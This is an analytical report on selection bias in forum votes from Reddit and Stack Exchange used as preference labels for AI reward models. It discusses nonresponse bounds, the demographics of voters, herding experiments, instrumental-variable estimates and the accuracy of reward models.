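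As the thread grows, the error gets larger relative to the standard error of a random sample of the same size. It is 3 times that standard error when the population is 1,000, and 30 times when it is 100,000. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives the corresponding result for election polls. If the share of people in the sample and the correlation both stay fixed, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size.

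Persuading more readers to vote reduces the bias only if it brings the ratio of the two voting propensities closer to 1. The factor √((N − n)/n) falls as n approaches N, but a stronger correlation can cancel that reduction. If the propensities double to 10 and 20 percent, the factor falls from 3.65 to 2.48, but ρ goes from −0.096 to −0.141. The votes are then 60 to 80, and the estimate is still 43 percent.

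In data from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in a survey. Even with a correlation that small, a sample of 2.3 million people, or 1 percent of eligible voters, would be only about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

Later work, including *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023), has applied the identity to very large vaccine surveys. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to criticism of one such survey, objects that the framework does not account for sources of error beyond sampling bias. This objection has some force for forum votes, because some votes express something other than preference, and the resulting measurement error would remain even if the whole population voted.

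### What the totals leave open

If 30 people in a population of 1,000 vote for A and 40 vote for B, the developer does not know what the other 930 prefer. If all of them prefer B, A's support is 3 percent. If all of them prefer A, it is 96 percent. These are the worst-case bounds that the economist Charles Manski introduced for missing data. Dominitz and Manski (2024) explain in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* that the width of the interval equals the share of people who did not respond, here 93 percentage points, and that even an unlimited number of respondents would not narrow it at the same response rate. Knowing the voters' ages or countries would not narrow it either, unless the developer also assumed something about the preferences of non-voters with those characteristics.

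They apply this to a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. About 1.4 percent of the people the pollsters tried to reach responded. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, the conventional estimate of Trump's support was 54.4 percent, plus or minus 2.5 points. With no assumption about the people who did not respond, the estimate becomes 50.1 percent, plus or minus 49.3 points.

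The 930 silent readers surely don't all agree, so Dominitz and Manski ask the analyst to state a believable range for their preferences and calculate the overall support it implies. If between 30 and 70 percent of the non-voters prefer A, overall support for A is between 31 and 68 percent. If non-voters differ from voters by at most 10 points, it is between 34 and 52 percent. Both ranges include a majority for A. The developer can be sure that B is the preferred answer only by assuming that non-voters differ from voters by less than about 7.7 points, but in the example they differ by 18.

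Another way to make the assumption explicit is through the propensity ratio. Little and Gelman (1997), in *Modeling Differential Nonresponse in Sample Surveys*, show how to recover the population's split from the observed split and the relative response rates of the two groups. In effect, the analyst divides each group's votes by its relative propensity. With 30 votes for A and 40 for B, different assumptions give these results:

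| How likely B's supporters are to vote, compared with A's | Share of the population who prefer A |
|---|---:|
| Half as likely | 27% |
| Equally likely | 43% |
| 1.33 times as likely | 50% |
| Twice as likely | 60% |
| Four times as likely | 75% |

Every row fits the vote totals equally well. A developer who uses the totals without adjustment assumes the second row is correct, usually without saying so.

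Little and Gelman also consider whether a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior distribution over the unknown quantities, solves the problem. In most problems the data eventually outweigh the prior, but here they never do, because they contain no information about the relative response rates. In one of their examples, 70 percent of people respond and 20 percent of those say yes. A prior that looks neutral produces an estimate of 28 percent even with unlimited data, while a prior that allows only modest differences in response rates gives 20.5 percent.

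Even the interval from 3 to 96 percent depends on knowing the size of the target population, and a dataset of forum vote totals doesn't record how many people could have voted but did not. Little and Gelman note that when the number of non-respondents is unknown, the bounds are 0 and 100 percent.

Survey evidence suggests that selection varies with the question. Lafférs, Mintal and Sutóris (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, studied the 2024 American National Election Study. They used people's ratings of the interview as a sign of how willing those people were to take part, and extrapolated from reluctant respondents to people who never responded. Assuming 65 percent nonresponse, their correction raised the share who were not at all satisfied with life from 2 to 15 percent, but left views on the death penalty almost unchanged. The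 estimates depend on non-respondents resembling an extreme version of reluctant respondents, which is hard to verify. Still, if selection can differ this much between two questions in one interview, a propensity ratio measured in cooking threads may be of little use in legal ones. A reluctant upvote also counts the same as an eager one, so vote totals contain nothing comparable to the interview rating.

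A developer can tell from the totals which answer the voters favoured and by how much, and can calculate how unequal turnout would have to be to reverse the result. That ratio is 1.33 in the example and would be 10 for a win by 400 to 40. The developer can use these ratios to rank labels by how much they depend on equal turnout, but not to determine whether B's supporters really were a third more likely to vote.

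## Who votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange: surveys and usage logs

To judge whether turnout is unequal enough to reverse a label, we need some idea of who votes. The evidence comes from surveys of people who use these sites, the sites' voting rules, and one research team's logs of what 309 Reddit users clicked on. Most of it describes a platform's users, but only some users vote, and far fewer vote on any particular answer. Even if a site's membership were balanced, accountants could still cast nearly all the votes on tax questions.

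### Who uses Reddit

The most reliable figures on Reddit's users come from a random sample of Americans. For *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,022 US adults between February and June 2025. Pew sampled home addresses and let people answer online, by mail or by phone, so nearly every adult had a chance of being selected. It then weighted the results to match the population by gender, race, education and other characteristics.

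MediaPost's *It's A Social Dilemma* summarises a survey in which 26 percent of adults said they used Reddit, up from 18 percent four years earlier. If the target population is American adults, about three-quarters of it does not use the platform. Adults under 30 are far more likely to use it than older people. JCK, a jewellery trade magazine, reports from the same survey that 29 percent of men, 23 percent of women and 15 percent of people with no more than a high school education said they used Reddit.

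The gap between men and women in Reddit use has a fairly small effect. Suppose that 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women prefer answer A, so a population with equal numbers of each is evenly split. Men would make up about 56 percent of Reddit users, and 51 percent of users would prefer A. Even if men were ahead by the same ratio, 1.26, at each of the five stages between using the platform and casting a vote, they would cast about 76 percent of the votes and support for A would reach only 55 percent. The error was 17 points in the earlier example, where turnout varied with the preference itself.

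A demographic imbalance among voters shifts the result only to the extent that the groups disagree. It can still flip a label when people are closely divided, and age or education may matter more than gender on some questions. But having equal numbers of men and women on a forum would remove only a small part of the possible bias.

Pew's figures cover only U.S. use of Reddit as a whole. They don't show who reads r/askbaking or r/legaladvice, and according to SHP's documentation, no demographic data exist for individual subreddits.

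### Who answers Stack Overflow's survey

For Stack Overflow, the main source is the company's annual Developer Survey, which is an opt-in sample. *Stack Overflow Survey*, a methodological note from OECD.AI, says the company recruits respondents through messages on the site, blog posts, email lists, banner ads and social media. The note describes them as likely to be highly engaged in the community. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) also cautions that the respondents are self-selected and may not represent developers worldwide.

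Stack Overflow (2026) published its latest survey in October, with 30,903 responses from 169 countries. In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* (2025), which had more than 49,000 responses, 20.4 percent came from the United States, 8.6 percent from Germany, 7.2 percent from India and 5.8 percent from the United Kingdom. The top ten countries supplied about 60 percent, and India was the only one of them outside Europe and North America. The Netherlands, with about 18 million people, supplied a third as many responses as India, with about 1.4 billion. Some of that difference must reflect how many programmers each country has, but some may reflect who uses the site or who answers its survey.

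Of the 2025 respondents, 27 percent were full-stack developers (who work on both the visible part of a website and its servers), 14 percent were back-end developers and 11 percent were students. Software architects made up another 6 percent, and developers of desktop or business applications 4 percent. More than half of respondents had been coding for over ten years, which suggests that few were beginners. A hospital analyst who writes a few scripts a month would not fit any of these five categories, the largest in the survey.

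Changes in occupation are hard to follow into 2026 because the company stopped asking respondents whether they were developers by profession. Our World in Data now uses respondents who say that writing code is a primary part of their job instead, which isn't quite the same group.

Many respondents also skipped questions. In 2026, a question about employer size drew 21,115 answers, but only 14,428 people, or 47 percent of all respondents, said how they felt about AI tools. Using these results to correct vote-based labels would mean adjusting one opt-in sample to match another.

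Even a perfect survey of users would not describe the voters, because it counts each person once, however often they vote. In 2025, a quarter of respondents said they visited Stack Overflow almost every day or more often, while 18 percent visited once a month or less. If every visit were equally likely to produce a vote, someone who visited 20 times a month would cast, on average, 20 times as many votes as someone who visited once.

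### Who is allowed to vote

Users across the Stack Exchange network still need 15 reputation points to cast a regular upvote and 125 to cast a regular downvote. Each person can normally vote on only 30 to 40 posts a day, which keeps any one enthusiast from dominating the totals.

An ordinary upvote gives the author of a post 10 points. A new user starts with one point, so a user who earns points only through upvotes needs two of them to gain the right to upvote and 13 to gain the right to downvote. Users also lose a point when they downvote an answer, but not when they downvote a question. The penalty is meant to discourage people from targeting each other, but it also discourages honest disapproval of answers, the posts developers compare when they make labels.

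Stack Overflow loosened these rules in 2025. According to Stack Overflow (2025), tens of thousands of users tried to vote each month but lacked the reputation. The company opened "free votes" to all eligible users in September and made them permanent in October. Each user gets five a week. Users with fewer than 15 points can use them as upvotes or downvotes, while those with 15 to 124 points, who can already upvote, can use them only as downvotes. Free votes count towards a post's score but don't change its author's reputation. A user with one point still can't downvote an answer, because that would deduct their only point.

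When the company made the change permanent, it was receiving roughly 1,000 to 1,200 free upvotes and 100 to 200 free downvotes a day, or 7,700 to 9,800 free votes a week. At five votes each, these could have come from as few as 1,500 people. Between 83 and 92 percent of the free votes were upvotes.

Some established users objected. One welcomed the general idea but wanted free votes scored separately, partly to reduce the incentive for fraud. Separate scores would also have helped anyone making preference labels, because Stack Overflow scores now combine votes from people who have earned the right to vote with votes from people who have not.

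It isn't clear how much the old thresholds distorted the results. When Stack Exchange was considering a similar experiment, *If more users could vote, would they engage more?* (2023) predicted that most people on the Mathematics site would not notice any difference. A user who replied to the announcement of free votes pointed out that the votes Stack Overflow had refused to count are available through the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for querying the sites' data. For each thread, researchers could compare the answer the counted votes favoured with the one the refused votes favoured. That would measure the coverage error from the reputation rule, at least among readers who tried to vote.

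### What 309 Reddit users did

For *Consumers and Curators* (2017), Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger recorded what Reddit users did before they voted, which vote totals don't show. They posted invitations in various subreddits, asking people to install a Firefox or Chrome extension. It recorded every click, page load and vote on Reddit while participants were signed in and not browsing privately. Participants consented to this and needed an account at least a week old. From August 2015 to July 2016, the researchers collected about 1.8 million interactions from 309 people.

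Most of these participants mainly read headlines. Reddit presents posts as a ranked list of titles, and the researchers counted a participant as opening a post if they followed its link, expanded its text or image, or went to its comments. Eighty-four percent opened posts on fewer than half of the pages they loaded, and a quarter did so on fewer than a tenth.

Voting was also uncommon, making up less than 1 percent of interactions for about half of the participants. Heavier users cast more votes, but votes were hardly a larger share of what they did. They therefore dominate vote totals mainly because they spend more time on the site.

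Participants voted on 41,540 posts, and in 30,421 cases (73 percent) they had opened neither the content nor the comments. Among those who voted, 31 percent had looked at the content or comments before fewer than a fifth of their votes, while about 17 percent of participants had done so before at least four-fifths. The researchers found no correlation between how many votes people cast and how often they voted without looking, though they had expected frequent voters to do so more often.

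The 73 percent figure probably overstates the share of uninformed votes. Some titles contain everything in the post, and a participant who had already read a news article elsewhere would still count as not having opened it. Even so, people who vote without opening a post can judge it only by its title and what they already know about the subject.

This figure doesn't apply to SHP or LitBench, which compare comments. Readers normally see a comment's text on the page where they vote on it, without opening anything. The researchers measured what participants had viewed only before votes on posts, although participants cast about 4.6 times as many votes on comments. The study also doesn't measure how often someone who upvotes one comment has read the comment it is later paired with, which would be more useful to know for vote-based labels.

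The logs suggest that people keep to a few communities. Even participants whose sessions typically lasted more than 53 minutes clicked or voted on posts in an average of only 1.5 subreddits per session, and the median participant subscribed to no new subreddits all year. If this is typical, few people may vote in both askbaking and legaladvice, and a dataset that pools 18 subreddits is closer to 18 samples of different voters than to a single sample of Reddit users.

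Glenski and colleagues accept that their volunteers do not represent Reddit's users, so they study how people vote rather than what they vote for. This limit is sensible, but people who let researchers record their clicks for a year may also browse differently from people who would refuse. The logs are also ten years old.

### Older votes and a changing audience

The share of American adults who use Reddit grew by nearly half between 2021 and 2025. Every post in SHP dates from before 2023, so most of the votes in SHP probably came from a smaller and perhaps quite different group of users than Reddit has now.

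Stack Overflow has been losing some visits to chatbots. In *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), Stack Overflow reports that 64 percent of respondents visit less often for simple questions, while 16 percent visit more often to check the sources of AI answers. Asked where they look for answers, 83 percent said they search online and 70 percent said they ask an AI.

These figures probably understate the change, because the company finds many of its respondents through its own site and mailing lists. A programmer who stopped visiting in 2023 is unlikely to see the survey banner. Responses have also fallen, from about 70,000 a year in earlier surveys to 49,000 in 2025 and 30,903 in 2026. A shrinking audience could explain the drop, but the survey also grew from 62 questions to 103, which may have put people off.

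Many people with simple questions are missing from both older and newer Stack Overflow votes, for different reasons. When they relied on the site, many read answers but could not vote because they had never earned 15 reputation points. The company let them vote in 2025, but by then many had started asking chatbots instead. The hospital analyst could have been missing from the votes in both periods, first for lack of reputation and then for lack of a reason to visit. This is a problem for a developer who wants to train a chatbot, because the developer most needs the preferences of people who now take their questions to chatbots.

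Stack Overflow used to close opinion-based questions, so its older votes mostly concern problems with a right answer. In early 2026, it made open-ended questions available to all users. Labels from these new threads will include disagreements about taste and experience, which are mostly absent from the older labels.

### When an expert crowd is the right judge

A narrow group of voters may be an advantage for some questions. Suppose two answers to a physics question contradict each other, physicists pick the correct one 90 percent of the time, and everyone else guesses. If 5 percent of the population are physicists, a person chosen at random will be right 52 percent of the time. A forum where most voters are physicists will produce a much better label than a representative sample of the public.

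Stack Overflow calls its sites "a sort of representative democracy", in which users with enough reputation may vote. Stack Exchange's *How does reputation work* describes reputation as a partial measure of a user's expertise and of their peers' respect for them. If a developer wants to know what competent physicists think, the general public is outside the target population, so its absence is not a coverage error. The problem in that case is votes from passers-by who upvote plausible but wrong answers.

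This is a good reason not to call every unrepresentative vote biased, but it doesn't show that forum voters are experts. Users need only two upvotes to earn the right to upvote, and they can get both from one question. The right applies to the whole site, so someone who earned it with a question about web design can vote on answers about cryptography. Stack Overflow also lets users who haven't earned the right cast five free votes a week.

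Experts who vote are also an opt-in sample. If physicists who favour one interpretation of quantum mechanics are twice as likely to vote as their colleagues, the label can misrepresent what physicists believe. Restricting the target population to experts stops the absence of laypeople from biasing the label, but the absence of experts who don't vote can still bias it.

The argument is strongest when someone can check the answer. If the analyst's script crashes on blank dates, whether a fix works doesn't depend on the analyst's background or the voters'. Expert voters are likely to spot the working fix, and the analyst would want the same one. A developer can run the code to check the fix instead of trusting the voters.

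The case for trusting experienced voters gets weaker when readers want something besides a correct answer. If two fixes for a script both work, an experienced programmer may prefer a single dense line, while an analyst who has to change the script next month may prefer ten lines with an explanation. Both preferences are reasonable. The label records only which answer won, so a developer using it can't tell whether it reflects expertise about code or an experienced reader's taste in explanations. This problem arises in almost every thread of explainlikeimfive, a subreddit included in SHP, because specialists can judge whether an explanation is accurate but only beginners can say whether it made sense to them.

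There is little case for preferring an expert crowd on questions of tone, values or personal advice. A lawyer can tell someone whether they could sue their brother over a loan, but legal training doesn't settle whether they should. Regularly voting on family disputes gives people practice at reading about them, not better values than people who don't vote. Agreeing with family advice or simply liking it, as many of Lu's upvoters did, takes no expertise. If a developer wants an assistant to advise the public, the public's preferences matter, so the missing voters are again a source of bias.

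A developer could therefore defend a group of voters as judges of a bug fix but reject the same group as judges of how to break bad news. Doing this properly would require sorting threads by the kind of judgment they require and stating a target population for each kind. A developer who trains a single reward model on a mixture of baking, law, philosophy and engineering threads treats the higher-voted responses in all of them as the same sort of evidence.

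### Who cast each vote

Choosing the right crowd for a question is of limited use if the developer can't tell which crowd voted. Stack Exchange displays each answer's net score, and people with 1,000 reputation points can click on it to see upvotes and downvotes separately, according to the help page *established user*. The separate counts show whether an answer with a score of 5 received few downvotes or many, but not who cast the votes.

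No public dataset records who cast each vote on the answers that developers turn into preference labels. Pew asked people about their age and education, but not how they voted on any comment. Stack Overflow's survey covers jobs and countries, but the company doesn't publish respondents' votes with their survey responses. Glenski and colleagues could link votes to individual participants, but only for 309 people. To protect participants' anonymity, they avoided collecting IP addresses or anything participants had written.

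## What moves a vote besides preference: experiments and causal estimates

Researchers can study what influences votes without knowing who cast them. Some have randomly varied what voters see, some have asked other people to judge the same items, and some have estimated causal effects from a site's logs. They have found that votes can depend on earlier votes, an answer's position on the page and its author's reputation, as well as on what readers think of the text.

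### A random first vote

Answers that get upvotes early usually go on to get more. Herding would produce this pattern, but so would quality, since a good answer appeals to early and late readers alike. Researchers can separate the two explanations by assigning early votes at random.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran this test on an unnamed social news site that, according to MIT News, works much like Reddit. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive a first upvote, a first downvote or no added vote. Because the assignment was random, the groups were about equally good to begin with, so the added vote explains later differences between them.

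The next person to view a comment was 32 percent more likely to upvote it if it had an added upvote. Comments with the added upvote ended up with ratings 25 percent higher on average.

An effect of that size could create a false label. Suppose readers like two comments equally and both would normally finish with a score of 40. If one gets a lucky first upvote and finishes 25 percent higher, the scores are 50 and 40. A developer using the *WorldPM* rule would record a preference that readers don't have. The LitBench rule would exclude the pair, because a lead of 10 is 20 percent of the winner's total.

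Added downvotes attracted some further downvotes, but also extra upvotes from readers who seemed to be correcting an unfair score, and the two effects cancelled out in the long run. Duncan Watts, who has run experiments on social influence, told MIT News that the difference between added upvotes and added downvotes would be easier to explain if the site's users were generally generous, and asked whether other sites would show the same positive bias.

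The researchers found herding in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in comments on economics, IT, fun or general news. If other sites follow the same pattern, herding would distort labels from changemyview, where people argue about opinions, more than labels from programming threads.

### Higher turnout or changed opinion

An added upvote can raise a comment's score by bringing in more voters or by changing how people vote. In a made-up example, lenient readers upvote 90 percent of the comments they vote on, and strict readers upvote 50 percent. The table shows how an added upvote might affect one comment, leaving out the added vote itself:

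| Effect of the added upvote | Votes from lenient readers | Votes from strict readers | Upvotes | Downvotes | Net score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No effect | 50 | 50 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Everyone is twice as likely to vote | 100 | 100 | 140 | 60 | 80 |
| Only lenient readers are twice as likely to vote | 100 | 50 | 115 | 35 | 80 |
| Readers think better of the comment | 50 | 50 | 80 | 20 | 60 |

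The added upvote can cause selection bias by bringing in more voters, which changes who is in the data. Because most votes are upvotes, the score can double even if the new voters are no more favourable than the old ones. The added upvote can also make the same people vote more favourably, which is measurement error if the developer wants to know what people think of an answer on its own. Developers usually need that independent opinion, because a chatbot's user sees no score beside the reply.

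Muchnik and colleagues could separate these effects because they observed the same users many times and knew whether each one upvoted, downvoted or abstained. If an added upvote mainly attracted lenient readers, the mix of voters would change, but each type of reader would vote as before. If it changed opinions, the share of upvotes would rise within each type. In a blog post about the experiment, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor reports little evidence that the added votes changed the mix of voters, but some evidence that they changed the share of upvotes within groups. The added votes also drew attention to the comments and increased voting overall.

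The separation is only as reliable as the grouping of users. If the strict readers who liked a comment became more likely to vote on it, the share of upvotes among strict readers would rise without anyone changing their mind.

The result also doesn't show that voters resemble non-voters. Self-selected voters judged both the comments with an added vote and those without, so any bias the two groups share cancels out in the comparison. The experiment measures how much one extra vote changes a score, not how far the score already was from the target population's view.

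### Random upvotes on Stack Overflow

A newer experiment found no herding. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) gave one or two anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions on Stack Overflow between June and October 2022 and compared them with questions they had left alone, 22,856 in all. After four weeks, the questions without an added upvote averaged 75 views. The upvoted questions averaged about 12 more views and were 9 percentage points more likely to have received a new answer, but other users gave them no detectable extra votes.

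This fits the absence of herding in the IT comments on the news site, but it is weak evidence about answers because the researchers upvoted only questions. There was also little voting to influence, since untreated questions gained an average of 0.07 net votes. In another table, the upvoted questions are 0.22 votes ahead after four weeks. That lead is hard to reconcile with either no extra votes or the one or two votes the researchers added.

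A single upvote can also change who is allowed to vote. About a tenth of the users in the experiment's sample were one upvote away from earning the right to upvote.

### Asking people who did not choose what to judge

Researchers can also compare vote totals with the opinions of people who never saw the votes. *GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) did this with an online game. Players saw two images from the same subreddit, with their titles but not their scores. They chose the one they preferred and guessed which had scored higher on Reddit. The game picked the pairs, so players couldn't seek out images they felt strongly about. In about a week, 2,660 people made 20,674 judgments on 400 pairs, or roughly 50 per pair.

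The majority preferred the image with the higher Reddit score in 68 percent of pairs, plus or minus 4.6 points, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Agreement rose to nearly 90 percent when one image had scored in the top 5 percent of its subreddit and the other in the bottom half. Every pair included at least one image from the top quarter, because test players complained that pairs of low-scoring images were too hard, so agreement across all possible pairs could well be lower.

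Individual players agreed with Reddit much less often than the players' majority choice did, preferring the image with the higher Reddit score only 54 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model that reproduced this split would give that image a reward 0.16 points higher than the other's.

Glenski and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to herding, ranking and other features of the sites. Their design can't establish this, because the players also differed from the voters. The players chose to play, many came from a subreddit about web games, and they judged the images months or years after the original votes.

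Reddit and the players disagreed on 32 percent of pairs, but some of that disagreement must be chance. If 55 percent of a population prefers one image, a random sample of 50 people will give the other image a majority about 20 percent of the time. The 32 percent figure therefore does not measure how often self-selection reversed a label.

Images are also an imperfect substitute for text answers. A viewer can take in a picture at a glance and needs no special knowledge to like it, which is partly why the researchers chose image forums. Someone comparing two answers about a tax form has to read both and may not know which is right, so votes on text could be less reliable than votes on images. But the images were posted separately, at any time between 2008 and 2015, while two comments in one thread answer the same question for much the same audience. That could make comparisons between comments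 more reliable. The 68 percent figure is a reason to distrust small score differences, but it isn't an estimate of how many SHP or Stack Exchange labels are right.

### Independent judgments of text answers

There is less evidence on text answers. In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019) built an imitation of Stack Exchange for paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and varied the order of the answers. Even a slight change in an answer's position could raise the chance that workers chose it by up to 30 percent, compared with a random order. The researchers attribute much of this to cognitive load, the mental effort of the task.

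These workers were paid to choose, so the effect of position does not depend on volunteers deciding whether to vote. It could also affect preference labels that a developer pays for, but the developer can show the answers to paid raters in random order, whereas forum voters have already seen them in whatever order the site used.

*Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* compares vote rankings of Stack Exchange answers with ratings from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which rated the answers' quality and the sentiment of users' comments on them. A ranking adjusted for position and herding agreed better with these ratings than the site's own vote-based ranking did. This suggests that raw vote totals reflect something besides quality, but only if GPT-4o is a good judge of quality. Its ratings also don't show which answer the target population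 would prefer. In a more direct test, independent readers, including some experts, would compare answers from real threads without seeing their authors, scores or original order.

### Finding causes in the logs

Few researchers can add votes to a live site, but anyone can download Stack Exchange's records. In those records, good answers tend to get more votes both early and later, so an ordinary regression, which measures how closely early and later votes move together, would overstate the effect of early votes.

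Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, tried to solve this with instrumental variables. An instrument changes the suspected cause but has no other connection to the outcome. They illustrate this with a standard example from economics. People with more ability may both stay in education longer and earn more, so comparing graduates with non-graduates doesn't show what the education was worth. Living near a college makes people more likely to attend one. If it has no other connection to earnings, researchers can compare people who live near a college with people who live far away, and attribute the difference in earnings to the difference in education.

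The same reasoning works for votes. Suppose the first answer posted to a question gets, on average, 3 more early votes and 1.5 more later votes than the second. If posting order affects later votes only through early votes, each early vote brings in 0.5 later ones.

Dev and colleagues applied a more elaborate version to 1.9 million answers on Stack Exchange's English, Math and Super User (computing) sites. Their instruments for early votes and position were an answer's place in the posting order and the time between the question and the answer. For the author's reputation, they used the popularity of questions the author had answered before, measured by total views, favourites, votes, comments and answers.

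The table gives their estimates of how early votes and position affected later votes. "Early" means the period in which a question's answers received the first 5 percent of their votes.

| Site | Early votes: ordinary regression | Early votes: instruments | Position: ordinary regression | Position: instruments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 0.803 | 0.442 | 0.215 | 0.401 |
| Math | 0.802 | 0.359 | 0.470 | 0.483 |
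| Super User | 1.814 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 1.209 |

Ordinary regression overestimated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. It underestimated the effect of position by a factor of up to 1.9, although the two methods gave nearly the same estimate on Math. The paper numbers positions from 1 at the top, so a positive figure for position would normally mean that answers lower on the page gained more votes. The researchers interpret positive figures as an advantage for answers at the top, so they presumably reversed the scale.

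Stack Exchange displays an author's reputation score and badges beside each answer. Dev and colleagues found that the score had a small effect on votes, while gold badges, the rarest kind, had a large one. Ordinary regression underestimated the effect of gold badges by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. The effect was about twice as large on the English site as on the Math site, perhaps because people find it harder to agree on what makes a good answer about English usage.

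### Whether the instruments are valid

Researchers can check that an instrument is related to the suspected cause, but they can't test directly whether it has some other connection to the outcome. Dev and colleagues acknowledge this and defend their instruments by argument, though the argument is weakest for badges.

Using instruments, Dev and colleagues estimated a larger effect of badges than ordinary regression did. Removing the influence of ability would normally give a smaller estimate, because able authors tend to earn more badges and write better answers, which should make ordinary regression overestimate the effect. Errors in the badge data may partly explain the result. Dev and colleagues had to assume that every voter saw the badges the author held before posting, and errors of this kind can make ordinary regression underestimate an effect. Alternatively, the instruments may be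 flawed.

The instruments are suspect because they partly reflect an author's experience. Dev and colleagues decided against using the number of answers an author had written as an instrument, because practice may make people better at answering. But the popularity measures they used instead are totals over all the questions an author has answered, so they also grow with the number of answers. If each question has 1,000 views, an author who has answered 100 questions has a total of 100,000, and one who has answered 10 has a total of 10,000. An average per question would have avoided this particular problem.

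The badge estimates also depend heavily on which instrument the researchers use. On English, ordinary regression estimates the effect of gold badges at 0.184. The estimate is 0.712 when the only instrument is the views of past questions, and 0.543 when it is their favourites. These two estimates differ by far more than their margins of error, and both are well above the overall range of 1.6 to 2.2 times the ordinary figure. If both instruments were valid and badges affected all answers in the same way, they should give similar estimates. Voters may well favour authors with gold badges, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

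The early-vote estimates are more believable, since removing the influence of quality should make the effect smaller, as it did. They still depend on the assumption that posting order has no other connection with later votes. In the example with the first and second answers, suppose the second is usually better because its author could read the first, and its quality alone would earn it 0.6 extra later votes. Each early vote would then add 0.7 later votes, not 0.5, so the estimate would be too low. If experts tend to answer first, it would be too high. Dev and colleagues adjust for the reputation authors had earned from earlier answers, but concede that this is not a true measure of expertise.

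The effect of early votes is also hard to separate from that of position, because Stack Exchange sorts answers by score by default. Dev and colleagues estimate both effects together, but *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment* argues that their method can't isolate one from the other. The objection is reasonable, because the two instruments also overlap. The third answer to a question is always posted later than the first two. A single estimate of the combined advantage of an early lead would be safer than separate figures for herding and position.

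### What the timestamp rule removes

The timestamp rule keeps only pairs in which the later comment scored higher. A head start therefore can't cause the earlier comment to be labeled as preferred, whether through more time to collect votes, herding or a place near the top of the page.

Suppose readers prefer the earlier comment in 100 pairs and the later comment in another 100. With its head start, the earlier comment wins 90 of the first 100 pairs and 40 of the second 100. If a developer keeps all 200 pairs, 150 labels are right, or 75 percent. The timestamp rule keeps only the 70 pairs that the later comment won. Of those labels, 60 are right, so accuracy rises to 86 percent, but the rule discards 90 correct labels along with 40 wrong ones.

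Herding is one possible explanation for the 10 wrong labels that remain. A later comment can get a lucky first upvote, as comments in Muchnik's experiment did, and overtake a better one. On a site that sorts by score, it then also gets the better position. The rule doesn't correct for this because it only removes the advantage of being posted early.

An author's reputation can also help a later answer win. A gold-badge holder who answers second can beat a newcomer's better answer, and the pair still satisfies the rule. The label then partly reflects what voters thought of the author, whom a chatbot's user will never see.

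The rule does not correct for unequal turnout. In the thread where 60 percent of people prefer A but B wins by 40 votes to 30, a developer who applies the rule will still record B as the preferred answer if B was posted second.

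## What reward models trained on votes learn

Reward models trained on forum votes predict votes on new threads better than chance, so the votes are not entirely arbitrary. The models also predict choices made elsewhere better than chance, which suggests that other people share some of the voters' tastes. Developers can't see who cast the votes, however, and neither result shows whether the voters resemble the people who didn't vote.

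### Predicting held-out votes

The *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset* (SHP) has two reward models of its own, both called SteamSHP, trained on its pairs and on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. The larger model has 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and picked the preferred response in 72.8 percent of test pairs. The smaller one has 780 million and did so in 72.0 percent. For a model trained on all the subreddits in the dataset, SHP reports accuracy of 65 to 80 percent, depending on the subreddit.

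Guessing would be right half the time, so accuracy above 50% shows that the text of two comments helps predict which one scored higher. But a model can reach this accuracy even when the votes have severe selection bias, and a consistent bias can even make votes easier to predict. If jokes win too often because the people who like them vote more, they do so in both the training and test threads, and a model that has learned to favour jokes scores better on the test.

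Low accuracy is also hard to interpret, because voters may be closely divided, or the score may depend on an answer's position on the page, which is not in the model's input.

### Votes before other labels

Forum votes first proved useful as preliminary training data. Askell and colleagues compared models that had trained on comparison pairs from public data with models that had not, after training both on the same 500 or 5,000 pairs from a later task. The tasks included choosing the better of two summaries, continuing a passage and making moral judgments. Large models learned more from the same number of later examples if they had trained on the public pairs first. Some of the public pairs came from Wikipedia edits, so the improvement can't be attributed to votes alone.

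The Qwen team found a similar benefit in *WorldPM*. After fine-tuning on about 7,000 purpose-made pairs, their 72-billion-parameter model predicted 66.7 percent of a set of human choices if it had first trained on votes and 64.8 percent if it had not. With about 800,000 fine-tuning pairs, the figures were 68.9 and 68.1 percent. All four figures are adjusted for the length and formatting of the answers. The votes helped less when the team used more fine-tuning pairs. Any bias from the votes might shrink too, but the team didn't measure that.

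### Three forums compared

The human choices in that test came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) turned 16,038 of these votes, from 6,120 people, into a benchmark for reward models.

To choose a forum, the Qwen team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. The table gives its accuracy in percent on the Arena votes, on telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and on RewardBench, a collection of chat, reasoning and safety tests.

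| Source of votes | Chatbot Arena votes | Correct answers | RewardBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 |

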